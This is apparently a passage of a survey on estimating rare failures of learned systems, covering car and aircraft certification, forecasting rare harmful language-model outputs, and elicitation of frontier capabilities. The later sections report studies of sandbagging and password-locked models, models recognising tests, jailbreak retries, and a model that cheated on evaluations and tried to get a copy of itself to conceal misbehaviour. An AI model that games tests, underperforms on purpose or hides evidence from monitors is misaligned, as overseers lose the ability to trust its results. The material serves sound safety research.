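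When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl say developers can either count every case, which is rarely feasible, or narrow the operating domain until the scores become normal and declare the rest uncertified. The second option could lead developers to choose a domain for its convenient statistics, even though the car will still meet the conditions they left out.

### What testing alone can establish

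Without an assumed curve, engineers have to run the system and count failures. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without a failure. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take about eight years to drive that many hours. Their owners would be using an unproven system all that time, and after a single failure the test would no longer support the claim.

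Butler and Finelli, NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

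They also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Programmers record how often a program fails as they remove bugs, then extend the trend to predict the failure rate of the final version. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers worked through the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The shortcut fails because the bugs that matter at this level cause failures too rarely to be found in a practical amount of time.

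Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test lasts only 16 days. A camera that takes ten images a second already receives inputs at that test rate, so testing it would take as long as operating it.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year of testing without a failure therefore gives about even odds of another year without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety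 standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Engineers usually have evidence besides tests, such as proofs about parts of the program or the record of similar systems. Bayes' rule combines this prior evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such detail for rates near 10⁻⁹. In a conservative Bayesian analysis, engineers make only one or two statements that they can defend, and assume the least favourable probabilities consistent with those statements.

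Suppose that engineers can justify a probability θ that the system has no faults at all, and the authority's limit is L failures per hour. In the least favourable case, a faulty system fails only slightly more often than L, because such a system is unacceptable and yet very likely to pass. After t hours without failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−Lt)).

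For θ = 90% and L = 10⁻⁹, this gives:

| Hours without failure | Confidence that the rate is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 million | 90.01% |
| 100 million | 90.9% |
| 750 million | 95% |
| 3 billion | 99.4% |

Any test a company could afford would barely change the engineers' initial confidence. If they need 95% confidence, almost all of it has to come from evidence they had before the test.

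The method helps more with an average failure rate than with a strict limit. After a million hours without failure, the same 90% prior gives an expected failure rate of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing alone would support only a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with 95% confidence.

For a learned model, though, engineers usually can't claim any real chance that there are no faults, because ordinary tests have already found some. If they can instead claim 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, they need about 830 million hours without failure to reach 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. If they can claim only 90% confidence that it meets the limit itself, no amount of testing will raise that confidence in the worst case, because a system exactly at the limit and one just above it are almost equally likely to pass.

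The prior claim therefore needs evidence nearly as strong as the conclusion. That evidence might be a proof covering part of the operating domain, or a long record of an earlier model in the same conditions. A good benchmark score is not enough, because it provides almost no evidence about failures that happen once in a billion hours.

### When the result no longer applies

In the example with glare, scratches and noise, the contribution from glare rises tenfold if the manufacturer starts selling the car in a place where glare affects 10% of driving instead of 1%. The total then reaches 4.6 × 10⁻⁹, more than four times the limit. Levy and Perl accept that such a change invalidates the certified rate. They suggest a monitor in the car should detect conditions outside the tested domain and start a fallback manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

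Updating a network also ends the guarantee, because retraining can change every weight, and a fix for glare may cause errors in the dark. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update. RoMA makes recertification quick. Levy and Katz used it to test all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 37 minutes.

Quick tests create a different problem, because developers can retrain a failed model and try again. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable model. If a developer submits 20 unacceptable versions and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. The risk is higher if the developer reuses test images, since each new version may be adapted to them. An authority would need to limit the number of attempts or demand more evidence at each one.

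None of these figures apply when someone chooses the input to cause a failure. Levy and Katz assumed random disturbances, such as a scratched lens, and considered them more realistic for aircraft than malicious ones. If one alteration in a billion makes the network miss a pedestrian, random damage will almost never produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Randomised smoothing also protects against malicious alterations, provided they fall within its certified radius.

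### What European aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed an approach for learned components that combines evidence about performance with controls on how developers build and use the model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of the reasoning. The report came from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, and is not binding.

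Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In an earlier project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean turned this into a W by adding steps for machine learning. Developers write requirements for the data, collect and label it, and decide how they will train and compare models. They train a model and evaluate it on data they set aside for that purpose. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it is still accurate and runs fast enough. An independent check establishes whether the data was complete, represented the intended conditions and was used correctly.

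Cima and colleagues wanted this process to support a guarantee of performance on unseen data. They said the guarantee requires inputs in service to come from the distribution identified during development, so the system needs a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. They also warned that the guarantee may become invalid if developers evaluate several models on the same test data without carefully controlling how they do so.

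Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, report that EASA considers a failure estimate necessary but not sufficient evidence. Their illustrative safety analysis covers a camera system that uses a neural network to help an aircraft land. A wrong pitch angle would be catastrophic, so it may occur at most once in a billion approaches. The limit for failing to detect the runway is one in 10,000. That failure is less serious because conventional systems check the network's output and the network does not operate the controls.

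Engineers can test for that limit directly, since about 30,000 approaches without a failure would establish it with 95% confidence. The learned component can be tested this way because the rest of the aircraft can tolerate its errors. Engineers still have to show that those other systems work when the network fails, and that a shared cause such as fog does not disable both.

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). A second proposal will apply this general framework to particular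 areas of aviation.

Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA has not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026 the agency extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 systems, which it classifies as advanced automation. In some of these operations, the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. Other equipment would then have to catch errors that a pilot on board might have noticed, or the learned component would have to meet a much stricter limit.

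## Language models: forecasting rare harmful outputs from a small sample

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 10 million. A developer who tries 100,000 queries before release has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If users then send a billion queries, they will get about 100. Using the formula for a run of passed tests, the developer can conclude from 100,000 queries without a failure only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce 30,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries.

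Developers might test a model on thousands of queries, while a released model may process billions a day, according to the AI company Anthropic's summary of its paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a way to estimate the risk of dangerous answers at that scale from tests in which none appear.

### Measuring how close each query came

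Because a language model usually draws each piece of its reply, called a token, at random, the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a reply to a given query shows a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A single reply is either harmful or not, but the elicitation probability shows how close the model came. They measured it in three ways:

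- They wrote a sentence containing the dangerous information and calculated the chance that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. This takes only one run, because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but it misses every rewording.
- They calculated the probability of the sentence's key word alone, given the query and the words before it. This is just as cheap but assumes that a user can write the beginning of the model's reply.
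- They drew many replies and counted how many contained the key word. This is closest to the real danger, but it is expensive.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk. To forecast how high these will go, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

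They then use extreme value theory, which also underlies the forecasts of rare overruns in flight software. If the largest scores follow the pattern called a Gumbel distribution, the upper end of the data lies close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

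A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries rises tenfold. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold rise:

| Number of queries | Size of exponent | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
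|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who drew one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no harmful replies. However, the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

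The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Combined with the test data, it also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply. For n queries with one reply each, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. The result can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%.

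### How wrong the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each.

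For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, much as RoMA does with an image classifier's confidence. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error of the line | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
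| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |

The line's forecasts were much better than the bell curve's, but their errors were still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Anthropic gives a better figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000.

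The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The forecasts are therefore estimates, not upper limits. Jones and colleagues suggested adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

Those tests used the probabilities of fixed sentences and key words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 replies to each query and counted the ones that contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5. The error was small partly because 100 replies cannot reveal a probability far below 1%, which leaves less room for a large relative error. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

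Jones and colleagues also studied misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job. Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not, but in those cases the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve. They cautioned that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

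Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. They expected the method to work at such scales, but checking this would require creating a billion queries, which would be impractical.

There is also no proof that the Gumbel pattern applies. Extreme value theory allows two other patterns, and Jones and colleagues supported their choice by analogy with how language models improve during training. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of the pattern from language model tests can be misleading. It proposes checking how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes when researchers move the point where the tail begins.

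### Making a rare output common, then correcting for it

Researchers can also estimate a rare probability without extrapolating from more common cases. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny compared with commercial models.

Wu and Hilton made the model always choose its highest-scoring token, so only the inputs were random. They drew the inputs from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each source, they chose 256 tokens, each of which the model produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

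The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different source that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces the output exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. The researchers draw inputs in which the word appears half the time, so the output is 500,000 times more common than it was with the original inputs. They count each occurrence as 1/500,000, and the average comes to one in a million. But they first have to find the word, and if their search misses it, the estimate is zero.

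Activation extrapolation avoids this search by using activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and output. One version splits the last set of activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. If an output requires one rare condition in each part, and each occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the real runs will probably not include both together. The artificial cases give a rate of one in 100 million, which is correct if the conditions are independent. If one condition makes the other ten times more likely, the estimate is ten times too low. Engineers make the same mistake when they multiply the failure rates of two pumps that share a cause of failure.

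Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation at every model size. A simpler kind of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat a single constant estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still saw promise in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. They gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

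The comparison also depended on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which developers would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without the correction. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

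Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method that reaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the cases from the stage before, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but no single stage is rare. The method beat or roughly tied with the others when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because it usually overestimated. That makes it more cautious, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be above the true value.

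The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has reported a method that estimates a network's expected output without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that the method is more efficient than random sampling on wide networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the result does not yet apply to working language models.

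### Whole replies from larger models

Harmful behaviour usually spans more than one token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete replies from models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They first showed why one reply per query is not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around safety training. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

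| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

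To avoid drawing 10,000 replies to each request, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. They drew replies from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. This method gave the same results as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

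Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. They measured the harm probabilities for 30% of the rewordings and used them to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. Both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, which made the test easier.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted another method from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change to move towards rare texts. They tested the method by estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. No one has yet tried it on harmful replies from a large model.

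### A determined user is not a random sample

Like the failure rates estimated for automatic braking, these forecasts apply to inputs drawn from a known source and do not limit what someone can get from the model by choosing queries deliberately. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, an innocent-looking rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. Someone can also repeat the same request. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

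Some researchers forecast the success of repeated attacks directly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success rates vary between queries according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a different curve and disputes earlier findings that success grows as a simple power of the number of attempts. Even a correct curve applies only to attackers who keep using the same random method. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes the distribution of queries, so the forecast no longer holds.

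### Do test queries resemble real ones?

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ. They suggested drawing the test set from past use or from a small trial release. But people may use a more capable model in new ways.

The model may also respond differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often a model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour. It did so in 0.018% of real traffic but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests. In simulations of real traffic, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

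The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a closer match. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in normal use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where it sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Both studies could count only what the models wrote, so they would miss a model that recognized a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves better in tests than in normal use, its measured elicitation probabilities are too low, and so is any forecast based on them.

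Agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to test realistically. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared tests with records of the institute's staff using the programming agent Claude Code. It distinguishes two reasons an agent might suspect a test. If the task itself looks like a test, the agent will also be suspicious when a real user sets it, so the test may still be representative of real use. If the suspicion comes from an artificial environment, such as a company network with almost no files, the agent may behave differently in real use.

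Small differences also compound over many steps. Suppose a harmful outcome requires a particular sequence of 20 user messages, and a simulated user is 10% less likely than a real one to send each message. The sequence will then be about eight times rarer in the simulation. As with ACAS Xu, testing single decisions is not enough. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, and noted that extending the work to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

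*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that Jones and colleagues' method predicts the agents' worst results more accurately. It uses extrapolation rather than importance sampling because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous with an agent that can act. During training, the researchers use part of each task set to make the forecast and the rest to represent deployment. Because both parts come from the same set, this test cannot show that the forecast will hold for a new kind of task.

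### Warning before the first failure

A developer who sees no harmful replies in 1,000 tests cannot tell whether the most dangerous query had a one in 10,000 or a one in a trillion chance of producing one. Elicitation probabilities distinguish the two cases, and the fitted line shows how quickly the risk grows with use. The developer can then retrain the model or add a filter before anyone has seen a failure. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can still justify these changes, as long as the developer doesn't treat a low forecast as proof of safety.

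A deliberate search for harmful outputs may find a failure so rare that no ordinary user would ever encounter it, or miss a more common one because the search didn't cover the inputs that trigger it. A forecast estimates how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, which helps developers decide which failures to fix first.

Jones and colleagues suggested that developers continue the measurements after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecasting how much longer the model could run at low risk. The forecast would then depend less on how well the original test queries matched real use, and developers could update it as users' requests changed.

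## Frontier models: estimating the greatest danger by trying to bring it out

Forecasts from sampled queries do not put an upper bound on what a determined user can get out of a language model. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, therefore try to imitate such a user by retraining a model, giving it tools and prompting it in many ways to find out how much harm it could help someone cause. Researchers call this elicitation. If strong elicitation cannot get a model to do serious harm, the developer concludes that ordinary use will not either, because ordinary users try less hard.

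*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument is attractive because developers don't have to know what people will ask or how often the model will refuse. Engineers reason the same way when they test a bridge with the heaviest lorry it will carry, but they know which lorry that is, while developers have to estimate the most harm a model could do.

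An inability argument can form part of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways someone could do serious harm with the model, chooses test tasks to represent each, and links the results to the overall claim. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, if an attack needs five skills and the model lacks one, the argument holds only if the attacker cannot get that skill from an accomplice or another program.

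### Retraining a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI used this approach in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once other people have copies of the weights.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker can retrain an open model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Other developers had measured only how often the released versions of their open models refused. Wallace's team considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using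 OpenAI's most effective training methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. They then trained it on specialist biology questions with access to a web browser, and on 264 cybersecurity exercises from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases any model that reaches "High". They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

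| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Equal or worse |
| Compared with open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
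| Absolute level | Above experts on one test, below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Solved none of the longest exercises without hints |

Retraining did little for cybersecurity because gpt-oss had never refused those tests, and web browsing rarely helped with them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers also warned against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of open models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach High without any single release looking important.

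### Would anyone else search much better?

A search for dangerous behaviour finds the highest score anyone has reached so far, and the true worst case may be higher. The conclusion that gpt-oss was safe enough to release therefore also assumes that nobody else will search much better. How much better depends on the gap between the highest score found and the score considered dangerous. If the best elicitation reaches 45% on a test and the developer considers 60% dangerous, the conclusion holds as long as nobody else raises the score by 15 points.

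Wallace and colleagues found some support for this premise. They tried several other ways of improving the model at cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most popular answer from several runs did not help. When different methods stop at about the same level, that level may be close to the model's limit.

But they listed reasons they might have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers also have more time than the developer, because the weights stay available while elicitation methods improve.

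The comparisons with other models had errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add, which made that comparison cautious. The comparison with o3 is less cautious, because any weakness in the retraining of gpt-oss makes it look safer than it is. OpenAI also relied on tests to judge o3 below High, and if those tests underestimated o3, they too made gpt-oss look safer than it is.

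An attacker can also simply try more often. Wallace and colleagues used this formula for the share of exercises that a model solves in at least one of k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If p is 10% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 14 attempts are enough for a 75% chance of success. If α is 0.5, 174 are needed. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional exercises would take 367 attempts. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

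### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

To measure how much elicitation misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such models by training them to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, they imitate a much weaker model. Researchers then try to bring out the ability without the password and calculate how much they recovered:

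recovery = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, and elicitation raises it to 50%, the researchers have recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the ability in full, and could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. The method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, as when a model is better at a task than the people testing it. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, whose most dangerous abilities may be ones that few people have.

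*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026) reported a method that alters a model's activations while it runs. The method matched fine-tuning (further training) on eleven locked models. On three locked models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden ability. In a real test, developers who recovered only 44% would not know it, because they would have no password to unlock the full ability for comparison.

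*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested another method, adding random noise to a model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared it with other methods on four versions of the Mistral language model. Two had an ordinary password lock, and the other two were "circuit-broken", meaning they were trained to disrupt their own internal processing when the password is missing. The table gives each version's accuracy without the password.

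| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Put five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Add random noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
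| New method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models. On the ordinary locked models, five worked examples brought out more than fine-tuning did, but on the circuit-broken base model they brought out less than half as much as the best method. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials. On the locked base model, fine-tuning all the weights averaged 28% over five trials, with a spread of ±17 points, so a developer who tried it once could have seen almost nothing.

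These experiments support using several unrelated methods, and they show that one method's failure to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. They do not give developers a correction factor for a real model. Researchers chose how the models in these experiments hide their abilities, and a model that underperforms for another reason might do it differently.

### One model, three estimates

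Elicitation also assumes that testers can tell when a model has succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

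| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the tests' reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

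METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is, but an inability argument needs evidence that the model could not have done the task. Cheating does not provide that evidence, because the model might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving out the cheating attempts did not solve the problem either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

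METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may be sound, but relying on OpenAI's scores makes it less independent of the developer.

### When a model recognises the test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. The main danger of such awareness for an inability argument is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the areas for which it was still developing evaluations.

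METR found it reassuring that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thought an ordinary test before release could not settle whether a model had learned to evade monitoring, because settling that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

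Tests can miss failures even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access.

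Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also be able to deliberately underperform on tests. A developer cannot rely on such a model's low test scores, so it must argue that the model is safe for some reason other than being unable to cause a catastrophe.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses the line

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, for capabilities that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated GPT-5.6 as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The model's release therefore already depended on safeguards, and OpenAI could cite what the model was unable to do only to argue that it was below Critical.

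OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Broadly, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had no proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it acted because it also lacked evidence that Astra was incapable of such attacks.

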